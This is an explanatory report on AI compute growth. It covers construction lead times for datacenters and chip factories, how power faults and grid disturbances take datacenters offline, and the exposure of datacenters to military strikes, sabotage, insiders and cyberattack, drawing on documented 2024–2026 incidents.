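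Efficiency looks like the weaker of the two. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two needed to keep progress accelerating. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are very uncertain. The model also leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so it probably overstates the chance of an explosion on fixed hardware.

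Others expect a large effect once AI can do all AI research. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives about a 60% chance that AI would then compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Most sites ordered at the start of that period would not have opened by its end.

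### Lead times from chips to chip factories

A developer that does need more hardware faces longer delays as its plans grow. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time at different levels of investment:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new datacenter | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
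| A very large datacenter or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new factory for advanced chips | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. The machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install them and raise the yield, the share of chips that work. A new factory also needs a building, which took about 2.5 years on average to construct in the United States between 2010 and 2020. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expected its Arizona factory to take about three years. Permits can add years. Federal environmental reviews took an average of 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to delay new factories less in the current political climate.

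Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. This fits the table, where investment rises tenfold four times, from $30 million to $300 billion, and the lead time grows from almost nothing to between four and five years. But the essay's central figure is eight months per tenfold increase, and it describes four months as plausible.

The essay used the rule to forecast a slowdown. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. Adding one year per tenfold increase would delay it by only about two years. The forecast delay is longer because the delays accumulate as investors build one stage, wait to see whether it makes money, and only then pay for the next, larger one.

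Epoch AI raises several objections to its own forecast. Investors might not need to wait for a new model's returns if they can predict them from tests. Companies can apply for permits before they have all the money, and a government could pay to speed up construction. The forecast also applies to a company's total compute, not to its largest training run, so a company could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. Growth could also be slower than forecast, because the essay may have missed some delays, such as the time needed to train workers.

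### Has growth slowed since the forecast?

There is little sign so far of the slowdown that Epoch AI predicted. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. The single-site record that Epoch AI tracks now doubles every seven months. The two datasets differ, so the comparison is weak evidence that growth has sped up, but it is hard to reconcile with a marked slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

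However, the amount of new capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. A possible further slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a gap between generations of chips. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will fall toward that rate. Most of the slowdown since 2023 came before the 2025 forecast, though, so it doesn't confirm that forecast.

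The forecast may still be right. It is about the dollar value of one company's compute, whereas these trends are in computing capacity, which grows faster because chips improve. The longest delays it predicts are also for projects much larger than any so far.

The table's lead times look slightly too long for the fastest companies. A campus with a gigawatt of facility power costs roughly $30 billion, which corresponds to a lead time of two to three years in the table, but the three campuses that have reached a gigawatt took 1.3 to 2.4 years.

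The weaker part of the forecast is the assumption that investors wait for results. Companies have instead built sites on overlapping schedules, which keeps growth fast but only works for demand they expect. If demand rises unexpectedly, they must wait the full lead time for anything they did not order in advance.

### How far could lead times shrink?

A developer whose AI had suddenly become far more valuable could pay very high prices for faster delivery. At first, this would mostly divert equipment from other buyers. Supply would grow later, as it did with piston engines for off-grid sites. The developer could also pay for night shifts, spare parts and building at several sites at once in case one is late. Epoch AI notes that there is little evidence on how much time extra spending saves.

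Emergency powers would help most with legal delays. Abilene's six-day air permit shows that a year of review isn't physically necessary. A government could also put datacenters first in line for transformers and turbines, but other projects would then wait longer, including power plants that the datacenters might need.

The fastest way to get more power would be to free up electricity that other customers use. The 3 GW that the hypothetical developer is adding is less than 2% of PJM's expected peak demand, so a government could free up enough by paying factories to use less or by rationing electricity. Full transmission lines would still rule out some sites.

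Political pressure could also slow construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US datacenter projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. A frightening jump in AI capabilities could strengthen that opposition, or lead governments to restrict AI development instead of speeding it up.

AI could shorten some tasks soon, such as designing buildings, preparing permit applications and scheduling crews. Physical work would take longer to automate, because existing factories would have to build the first robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It finds that physical output would double about every year, compared with every few decades now.

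That would be extraordinarily fast for a whole economy, but AI computing capacity already doubles faster because it starts small and takes a growing share of the world's chips, power and money. Once that share stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as industrial output and improvements in chips allow. The estimate also describes an economy that is already fully automated, and gives little indication of how long full automation would take.

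| Step | Usual time | Fastest known case | What would still cause delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get chips | About half a year to buy | Hours to days to rent about 1,000 | Competition for the same chips |
| Get an air permit for a gas plant | Up to a year or more | Six days (Abilene) | Lawsuits and pollution limits |
| Open the first building | 16 to 33 months | 122 days in an existing factory (Colossus) | A shortage of suitable buildings |
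| Reach 1 GW on one campus | Two years or more | 1.3 years (Colossus 2) | Power and cooling equipment |
| Connect to the grid | Four years on average in the US | No wait for the first buildings where a substation had spare capacity (Abilene) | Large transformers, which take two to four years |
| Install on-site gas turbines | Three to four years for large models | Nine months from order to the first five (Abilene) | Gas supply and a limited number of turbines |
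| Upgrade a chip factory | About two years | No clear case | Chipmaking machines, which take 12 to 18 months |
| Build a new chip factory | Four to five years | No complete case; US construction alone averaged 2.5 years | Machines, permits and low yields at first |

The fastest projects are a poor guide to what a whole industry could do, because most of them relied on existing infrastructure, such as an empty factory or a substation. Once companies have used up such sites, later projects take closer to the usual time. There is much less evidence that anyone can build chip factories faster.

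### Software-led and industrial growth

If AI research can accelerate on existing hardware, construction limits might not hold capabilities back. The main gains could come within months or a year, before most new sites opened. Compute would still limit how many copies of the new systems can run, so most customers might have to wait for the benefits.

If research needs many more experiments, a software-led rise would probably bring a burst of faster progress and then slow down until new compute arrived. Sites ordered after the rise began would take about one to three years, though a small amount of capacity in existing buildings could be ready in as little as four to eight months. Such a slowdown looks somewhat more likely at present, because the feedback that Cunningham and colleagues measured was still below their threshold and Tadepalli's borderline result leaves out two of the ways compute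 could limit progress.

A rise that required new datacenters or chip factories would take longer. If existing chip factories could meet the demand, building datacenters and their power supply would take roughly two to four years, or perhaps one and a half to two with emergency permits and power taken from other users. If new chip factories were needed, the first large increase in computing capacity would take about five to six years, including time to install the chips. An all-out effort might cut that to three or four years, but only if permits took almost no time and the chipmaking machines arrived while the factory was being built.

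## How do equipment faults and grid disturbances take datacenters offline?

Most serious datacenter outages start with a power problem. These outages can be short if the equipment survives, but a fire can shut down a site for weeks. A single grid fault can also make many datacenters disconnect within seconds, and the sudden drop in demand then disturbs the grid further.

### What usually goes wrong

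Uptime Institute, which certifies datacenters, regularly surveys owners and operators about their most recent serious outage. In recent years, respondents have blamed power for about half of these outages, far more than cooling, networks or computer systems. The surveys cover datacenters of all kinds and rely on self-reporting, so they are better evidence of which faults are common than of how often large AI sites fail.

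Losing grid power normally stops the servers only if backup power fails to take over, for example because a battery has worn out or a generator won't start. Backup equipment sits idle most of the time, so its faults can go unnoticed until it is needed.

Large sites have so much backup equipment that some of it will often fail. If each of the 40 generators in Argonne's 100 MW design starts 99% of the time, all 40 start in 67% of grid outages (0.99^40). In the other third, at least one pod loses power when its batteries run out, but each pod is only 2.5% of the site.

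A cooling failure leaves less time to react. Suppose a 100-kilowatt rack is cooled by 200 liters of water that can no longer release its heat. The water would warm by one degree Celsius about every eight seconds, or 20 degrees in under three minutes. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 rack uses 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), so it would warm the same water by 20 degrees in about a minute and a half. If the pumps also stop, the chips overheat even sooner.

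Extreme weather can cause several faults at once. A heat wave makes chillers use more power just as other customers turn on their air conditioning. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that cooling at a 150 MW Meta cluster sometimes needed more power in summer than the planners had allowed for. A flood or ice storm can bring down the grid connection and keep fuel trucks from reaching the generators.

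Software errors can stop servers even when they have power and cooling. They can also cause power faults, because operators rely on software to run more chips on a fixed power supply. Meta's cluster uses a program called Dimmer, which measures power use every second and slows the GPUs when a switchboard nears its limit. If Dimmer failed during high demand, circuit breakers could trip and cut power to the racks. Meta therefore has each server return to a safe power limit if it stops receiving Dimmer's signal.

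### The fire at South Korea's government datacenter

On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which houses servers for much of South Korea's government. Workers were moving the site's backup batteries away from the servers as a precaution against such fires. The fire burned for about 22 hours.

The fire destroyed 96 computer systems, and officials switched off the rest of the site to keep the servers from overheating because the cooling had failed. They first counted 647 systems out of service and later raised the figure to 709. People lost access to mobile identity cards, post office banking and the main website for public services. Civil servants lost 858 terabytes of files from a shared drive that had no backup elsewhere.

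The government restored the most important services first, so post office banking returned within days. Only about 30% of the systems were working two weeks after the fire, and it took until mid-November to restore nearly all of them. Some systems moved to another government datacenter in Daegu.

A fire like the one in Daejeon could have the same effects on an AI datacenter, although the Daejeon site was not one. Once the building has clean air, power and cooling, operators can restart servers that they only switched off. They must replace burned servers, and new GPUs usually take months to arrive.

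### Six voltage dips in Northern Virginia

Datacenters can also disconnect from the grid when nothing on their own site is broken. The best-documented case happened on the evening of July 10, 2024, in the part of Virginia served by the utility Dominion. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) describes it in its January 2025 review, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

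A device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Circuit breakers disconnected the line and then automatically reconnected it, which they normally do because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit, and the area had six in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds.

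The grid's protection worked correctly, and the utility disconnected no customers. The datacenters disconnected themselves, and about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared. How long each one stayed away depended on its backup system:

- **Battery systems** usually take over during the dip and return the servers to the grid once the voltage recovers.
- **Rotary systems** use a flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts. Staff typically have to switch the site back to the grid by hand.
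- **Systems that count dips** move the site to backup after several dips in a short time, typically three in a minute, and keep it there until staff reconnect it.

The counting systems account for most of the loss. About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. A single short dip would probably have had a much smaller effect.

A sudden loss of demand leaves power plants producing more than customers use. Generators speed up, which raises the grid's frequency, and voltage rises because the lines carry less power. In a 2024 incident, the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 107% of normal before operators lowered it by switching off equipment that had been supporting it. NERC did not consider either rise dangerous, but noted that operators have traditionally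 planned for the sudden loss of a large power plant, not of so much demand.

Reconnecting datacenters to the grid also requires care, because power plants might not be able to increase their output fast enough if 1,500 MW of demand returned at once.

### A much larger loss in 2026

The same area had another loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025, and a far larger one on July 22, 2026. That morning, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service in Northern Virginia. PJM, citing preliminary findings from Dominion, reports that 2,970 MW of datacenter demand dropped off the grid first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to drop off.

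Total demand in PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a drop of about 3,800 MW. The two waves add up to slightly more than that, perhaps because demand elsewhere changed in the meantime. Operators reduced output from power plants and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, less than the 30 that NERC's rules allow.

The second wave is more worrying because it shows that one group of datacenters can cause others to disconnect from the grid. In a worse case, the high voltage could also damage equipment or disconnect power plants.

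In August 2026 PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, but in November, when it asked for new rules, it wrote of "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". The second description helps its case for the rules, but both can be true, since operators controlled this event but might not control one several times as large.

PJM already serves about 10 GW of datacenters and similar customers of at least 50 MW each, and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). The July event involved demand equal to more than a third of the existing total. If the total reaches 40 GW, the same share would be about 15 GW. The share could be smaller, though, because the new sites will be more spread out and a voltage dip mostly affects sites near the fault.

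These events may not have interrupted any computing, because the servers switched to batteries and generators. A datacenter with good backup loses little by leaving the grid early to protect its equipment. The risk falls mostly on the grid's other customers, which is the main argument for regulation.

### New rules for staying connected

Regulators want datacenters to ride through short disturbances, which means staying connected or returning quickly once the voltage recovers. Grid operators had a similar problem with solar and wind farms, whose electronics also disconnected them during minor disturbances. PJM and its members agreed on voluntary guidelines for those farms in 2019.

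NERC first relied on warnings, recommending better practices in September 2025 after planning studies had failed to predict the datacenter losses, as NERC (2026) acknowledges. Replies to those recommendations showed that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures for datacenters.

In May 2026 it issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. It asked utilities and grid operators to include datacenters' backup settings in their grid models, work out how much demand a single fault could remove, and test new sites at voltages 10% above and below normal. They had to report their progress by August but face no penalty for ignoring the advice.

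FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order issued six days before the July event, requires NERC to submit its first binding standards for computational loads by December 31, 2026, and a plan for further ones by March 1, 2027. The first standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They cover grid studies, communication with operators, and coordination of protective equipment, but they do not set minimum requirements for riding through a dip. PJM expects NERC to add those requirements in 2027.

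On November 16, 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve its own ride-through requirements, to take effect on January 16, 2027. New sites of 50 MW or more would have to meet them before connecting. Existing sites would have a year to comply, so a repeat of the July event would remain possible through 2027 even if FERC approved the plan at once. PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of that event if datacenters had been following them.

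Smaller datacenters could remain outside NERC's registration rules. NERC originally planned to register sites of 20 MW or more, but its August 2026 proposal raised the threshold to 50 MW. Ten 40 MW datacenters with the same backup settings could still remove 400 MW of demand from the grid at once.

Compliance may be cheap for many sites with battery systems, because the batteries only have to cover a fraction of a second. Some operators may only need to change when their equipment switches to backup and how it returns to grid power. Rotary systems could be harder to adapt, since staff usually reconnect them by hand.

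### Why training makes power demand swing

AI training can disturb the grid even when nothing has failed. A training run's hourly average power use is steady, like that of a steady industrial customer, but within each hour its GPUs repeatedly switch together between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes much less.

An Nvidia H100's power draw can drop by 80% almost instantly when it stops calculating, according to *EasyRider*. Meta's cluster has 83,000 newer GPUs, each normally limited to 1,020 watts. If they all dropped by 80% from that limit at once, demand would fall by about 68 MW and then jump back moments later. Demand from a cluster ten times as large would swing by nearly 700 MW.

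Swings like these make voltage rise and fall and put stress on transformers. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns that the swings can also match the natural frequency of rotating machinery, such as a power plant's turbine, so that each swing adds to the machinery's vibration.

Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia compared three remedies on real hardware and in a simulator, and concluded that operators should combine them (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, 2025).

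**Software** can give the GPUs pointless calculations to do while they wait for results. This needs no new equipment but wastes electricity. Choukse and colleagues' version starts the extra work when it detects a drop in activity. Meta's engineers considered a similar approach but decided against it because it would have required too many changes to their training software and their power sensors were too slow to trigger it. They instead run the extra work continuously and reduce it when the real work needs the chip.

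Meta's program can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU, or about 66 MW across the cluster in the example above, almost enough to fill the 68 MW gap. In a test on a large training cluster, it eliminated the power swings and slowed training by less than 3%. If the GPUs spent a tenth of their time waiting, the program would waste roughly 7 MW on average.

**GPU controls** can limit how fast a chip's power draw rises and falls, and keep the draw above a set minimum. These controls work with any training software, but only on chips that support them. Keeping the draw above the minimum also wastes energy.

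**Energy storage** can absorb power when the GPUs slow down and return it when they speed up. This wastes much less energy but adds equipment to every rack or building. Spreading an 80-kilowatt drop in a rack's demand evenly over 30 seconds takes only about a third of a kilowatt-hour of storage. *EasyRider*, a design from Stanford University, uses storage to smooth swings over 30 seconds or more, but its prototype handles just 10 kilowatts, about a tenth of what a current AI rack draws.

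Another advantage of storage is that batteries can still soften the drop in demand if a whole training run crashes, when software on the failed servers may stop too.

### AI sites without backup generators

Some AI companies now accept more outages in return for a cheaper site that opens sooner. SemiAnalysis reports that Meta aims for only 99% availability at many of its own AI sites, which allows about 88 hours of downtime a year. Some AI sites have no backup generators.

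In Argonne's design, a site with 1 GW of IT power would need about 400 generators. A company that builds without them doesn't have to buy and maintain the engines, store their fuel, or wait for their delivery and air permit.

Suppose generators would raise a 1 GW site's availability from 99% to 99.9%, saving 79 hours of downtime a year. The site has fixed costs of about $7.9 billion a year, or $0.9 million an hour, so those hours are worth roughly $71 million. Over 15 years, the savings total about $1.1 billion, or $2.7 million per generator before interest, fuel and maintenance. Whether the generators are worth buying depends on whether they cost less than that once those expenses are included.

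The time saved can matter far more. A site that opens one month earlier gains about 730 hours of operation, roughly what it would lose over nine years by running at 99% availability instead of 99.9%. Leaving out the generators therefore makes sense if they would delay the opening, but it saves little time if the site is waiting for a transformer anyway.

This calculation treats every hour of downtime as equally harmful. That is roughly right for research that can wait and for training runs, which can restart from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), but it is wrong for a service that hospitals or businesses need at a particular moment, unless another site can take over. A storm that cuts the grid connection for a week would also cause nearly two years' worth of expected downtime.

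Voltage dips are also a greater risk to sites without generators. In July 2024, a datacenter with generators could run on them for hours until staff reconnected it to the grid. One with only batteries would have had to reconnect within minutes or shut down. Better ride-through settings would therefore protect these sites' own computing as well as the grid.

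## How exposed are datacenters and their power supply to deliberate attack?

Attackers have put large commercial datacenters out of service for more than eight months. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026, and a strike in April damaged a fourth. In peacetime, extremists have plotted to bomb a datacenter and have damaged power lines and substations, but there is no well-documented case of saboteurs or hackers shutting down a large AI site.

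### The strikes of March 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, groups its datacenters into regions. According to Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, each region has at least three availability zones, all within 100 km of each other. If one zone fails, the others take over its work. This protects customers against a fire or a local power cut, but one military campaign can reach every zone in a region.

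On February 28, 2026, US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states. Amazon's public notices (AWS, 2026) are the most direct record of what happened at its sites. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, "objects" struck an Amazon datacenter in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire. Firefighters cut power to the building and its generators while they put out the fire. The next morning, Amazon reported trouble in a second UAE zone and in a zone in Bahrain, about three minutes apart. Later that day, it confirmed that drones had caused the damage.

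Losing a second zone in the UAE was much more serious than losing the first. AWS designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, and the service kept working normally on March 1. After the second zone went down, many attempts to store or retrieve data failed. Customers couldn't start new servers anywhere in the region, although the third zone still had power.

The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* describes an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. The document listed 14 server racks out of service and five others affected in the worst-hit building. If that list is complete, most of the servers weren't directly damaged but still couldn't run, because the building had lost its power and cooling.

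Accounts differ on how many sites Iran hit directly. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that drones or missiles struck all three. The internal document lists one direct and one indirect hit in the UAE. Amazon's public notice lists two direct hits in the UAE and damage in Bahrain from a drone that landed near the site.

Amazon's public count is the most reliable because the company could inspect the buildings, and EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still gave the same numbers in late October. The internal document may use a narrower definition of a direct hit. Including the second Bahrain site, which Iran damaged in April, four sites were damaged, at least two of them by direct hits.

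### Which services failed, and why Iran attacked

The outage disrupted a dozen core cloud services and affected financial institutions, according to Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app stopped working, though the bank blamed a regional IT disruption without naming Amazon. Payment services, delivery apps and business software also failed.

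The damage stayed regional, which Chan contrasts with earlier software faults at AWS that caused outages around the world. Customers who could move quickly lost little. Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day. But MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* reported that the database company's customers could not run, move or back up their databases in Bahrain, and could not recover data held only there.

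Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes on AWS data centers and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was an attempt to learn how such centers support enemy military and intelligence work. The US military uses AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. Nobody has shown publicly that the strikes affected military computing, and AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim.

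Three sites of one company were damaged within a day, which is hard to explain as coincidence. The Bahrain strike alone is weak evidence of intent, because a drone that lands beside a datacenter may have missed it or had another target. Kahn reports that these are believed to be the first deliberate attacks on datacenters from the air. If armies rely more on commercial AI, their enemies will have more reason to attack datacenters again.

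### From several hours to more than eight months

Amazon's estimates of the recovery time grew with almost every assessment:

| Date in 2026 | What Amazon reported |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery of the first UAE zone is several hours away |
| March 2 | Recovery in both countries will take at least a day |
| April 30 | Restoring normal operations in both regions will take several months |
| September 15 | Amazon cannot recover data and systems held only in Bahrain or only in one UAE zone |
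| Mid-November | Nearly every service in both regions still has the worst status on Amazon's page |

Further attacks explain part of the delay. On March 23, Amazon confirmed that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain region (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). At the start of April, an Iranian strike reportedly damaged another Amazon site there. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility and blamed Iran, but did not name the company (Daily Sabah, *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*). Amazon later confirmed that it had lost a second zone in April, which made the whole region unavailable. Most customers had moved out by then, because Amazon had been advising them to do so since March.

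The September notice concerned data and systems, and Amazon has not withdrawn from either country. It is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and says it will give another update on Bahrain in early 2027, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. By then, Bahrain will have been without full service for at least ten months.

A single attack in peacetime would probably cause a shorter outage than the strikes in the Gulf did. Repair crews there worked under the threat of more strikes, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy equipment. Amazon may also have had less urgent need to return quickly to a war zone because it could serve its customers from other regions. The Daejeon fire is a better guide to recovery in peacetime, and restoring nearly all the systems there took about seven weeks.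 But a site that lost its large power transformers could take far longer to recover than the sites in the Gulf or Daejeon.

### How much this says about AI datacenters

The damaged sites ran general cloud services, while the largest AI training sites are in the United States, much farther from Iran. But the training sites' physical security has similar limits. Guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders, and some sites also have vehicle barriers and doors that resist forced entry. A security consultant quoted in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) said protection against missiles "has not been the top priority".

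The Middle East analyst Jesse Marks, whom Jones also cites, argues that datacenters are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than oil refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have defended for years. If he is right, a datacenter's exposure depends less on the building than on whether a government's air defenses cover it. That is a reasonable view of the missile threat, but air defenses can't stop saboteurs.

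The threat in the Gulf continues. In late March, the Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies as possible targets. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish countries that help AI companies he accuses of aiding attacks on Iran. EnterpriseAM reports that construction of more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the region has generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. The UAE is considering spreading its planned 5 GW AI campus across the country.

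### Gladstone AI's warning about cheap sabotage

Gladstone AI, a US firm that advises on AI security, warned of a different danger almost a year before the strikes. Its team visited datacenters with former special-forces operators, asked how an attacker might disable them, and published the results in *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025. The report's best-known finding is that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could idle a $2 billion site for six months or more.

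At Epoch AI's current prices, $2 billion pays for about 53 MW of IT power. Six idle months would waste roughly $210 million in fixed costs, or 7,000 to 10,000 times the cost of the attack. But 53 MW is about 4% of Colossus 2's capacity. Even if Gladstone is right about the smaller site, an attack with the same budget might not stop a gigawatt campus, which has many buildings and separate electrical systems.

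The claim that sabotage can cause long outages is easier to believe than the claim that it is cheap. Large power transformers can take years to replace, and Amazon's Gulf sites have been down for more than six months after drone strikes. But those strikes don't show that sabotage is cheap, because a national military with a large stock of drones carried them out.

The evidence for the low cost comes from a few interviews and site visits. Former special-forces operators are well qualified to judge whether a small team could get past a site's defenses, but their judgment is not a test, and the sites visited may not represent the rest. Gladstone redacted much of the report, which is sensible for a document about sabotage but prevents outsiders from checking its reasoning. Readers can't tell, for example, whether the cost estimate includes planning and failed attempts. Gladstone also campaigns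 for stronger AI security, so it has an interest in alarming findings.

Gladstone also found cheap fixes for some of the weaknesses. This makes the report more credible, since a firm that only wanted to cause alarm would have little reason to mention fixes. The finding also suggests that operators had not looked for the weaknesses before. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, similarly told Kahn that officials he had interviewed about critical infrastructure rarely considered such risks systematically.

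But because the fixes are cheap, the estimate could go out of date quickly. A company that acted on the report in 2025 may have fixed the vulnerability within months, and nobody outside the industry knows how many did. The $20,000 figure is best read as a credible warning about some sites in early 2025, not as an estimate for the typical AI datacenter today.

### Extremists and insiders

At least one extremist has tried to attack a datacenter in the United States. In April 2021, the FBI arrested a Texas man who had tried to buy explosives from an undercover agent and planned to blow up an Amazon datacenter in Virginia. He hoped to knock out about 70% of the internet, but destroying one datacenter could not have done that. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

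AI gives extremists new reasons to attack datacenters and their power supply. Some blame datacenters for using too much energy, and others see AI as a threat to humanity or as a tool of governments they oppose. In April 2026, West Point's terrorism journal, *CTC Sentinel*, covered threats and violence linked to datacenters, which the Soufan Center, a security research group, has also followed. But nearly all opposition to datacenters is lawful, and residents have stopped far more computing capacity by going to planning meetings or suing over gas plants than any violent group has.

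Many extremists have targeted the electricity grid rather than datacenters. In 2025, a US court sentenced a neo-Nazi leader to 20 years in prison for planning attacks on substations around Baltimore. The attacks could have cut power to a nearby datacenter, even though the plot was not about AI.

Insiders are a more immediate problem for AI companies because they already have access. In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. It denied reports that the damage involved 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars. In 2018, a former Cisco engineer deleted 456 virtual machines from the company's cloud systems five months after resigning. More than 16,000 customer accounts went down for up to two weeks.

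Insiders can also steal technical information. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. Such information could help a rival build datacenters or help an attacker understand existing ones.

These cases involved software and data. There is much less public evidence of insiders disabling a datacenter's power or cooling, though companies might keep such an incident quiet. Construction gives more people access. A campus like Abilene needs thousands of workers, and a company in a hurry has less time to vet them.

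### Cyber intrusion and foreign components

Datacenters use networked software to control their power and cooling, so an intruder might be able to shut down a site without going near it. No well-documented attack has done this to a large AI datacenter. The closest evidence comes from other infrastructure.

In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Utility workers restored it within about six hours, mostly by operating equipment by hand. In May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline for five days as a precaution, although the hackers were not known to have reached its controls.

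Both outages were short because the equipment survived. Cyberattacks can also cause physical damage, as the Stuxnet worm did to Iranian uranium centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. Similar damage to a datacenter could take as long to repair as fire damage. But such an attack would require detailed knowledge of the site and probably the resources of a state, which makes it less likely than an attack that only switches equipment off.

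States seem to be preparing for such attacks. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese government hackers had kept access to the networks of some infrastructure operators for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt services in a crisis. China denies this. The intrusions are well documented, but the agencies inferred the plan to use them. That inference is reasonable because the networks held little worth spying on.

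A foreign supplier could hide something harmful in a component or refuse to deliver it. The evidence for hidden functions is limited. In 2025, US experts reportedly found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters. Nobody has shown that the manufacturers put them there for sabotage, or that anyone has used them to disrupt a US datacenter.

Refusal to deliver is much better documented. In April 2025, China restricted exports of several rare-earth metals, and some carmakers had to pause production. The United States has similarly restricted exports of advanced chips to China. An American datacenter that needed Chinese electrical parts could face a long delay if relations worsened, and it would be most exposed just after an attack, when it needed replacements. The danger varies by product. For example, the United States imports most of its large power transformers,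 but mainly from friendly countries such as South Korea and Mexico.

### The sites compared with the infrastructure that serves them

The power lines and pipelines that serve a datacenter are easier to reach than the datacenter itself. They can run for hundreds of kilometers, mostly without guards, and belong to other companies, while the datacenter has walls, guards and a single owner who loses a lot of money if it stops. Substations are easier to protect than lines because they occupy a small area, but they are harder to repair.

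Attacks on power infrastructure have so far usually caused shorter outages than the strikes on Amazon's sites:

| Attack | Customers who lost power | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Substation in California, 2013 | Very few, because the utility rerouted power | 27 days to repair the substation |
| Two substations in North Carolina, 2022 | About 45,000 | About four days |
| Power lines in Berlin, September 2025 | About 50,000 | About two and a half days |

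The attackers in Berlin claimed in an anonymous letter that their target was a technology park. They cut power to the park without entering it, and also to tens of thousands of households. An attack on the grid can therefore cut power to a well-guarded site, but it also harms many people unconnected to the site, which may deter attackers who want public support.

These outages were short because utilities could send power by other routes or repair the damage with parts they had. An outage at a very large datacenter may last longer. A utility can reroute a small town's power over neighboring lines, but few grids have a spare gigawatt of transmission capacity at one location. The outage would be longest if an attack destroyed a large transformer and the utility had no spare.

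A sustained military campaign can do much more damage than isolated attacks. Between March and May 2024, Russian strikes destroyed or disabled about 9 GW of Ukraine's generating capacity, by the government's count. That was about half of the country's peak demand the previous winter, and rolling blackouts followed. Reuters noted in March that CSIS had warned, shortly before the strikes on Amazon, that Iran and its allies could attack both datacenters and the energy supply for computing.

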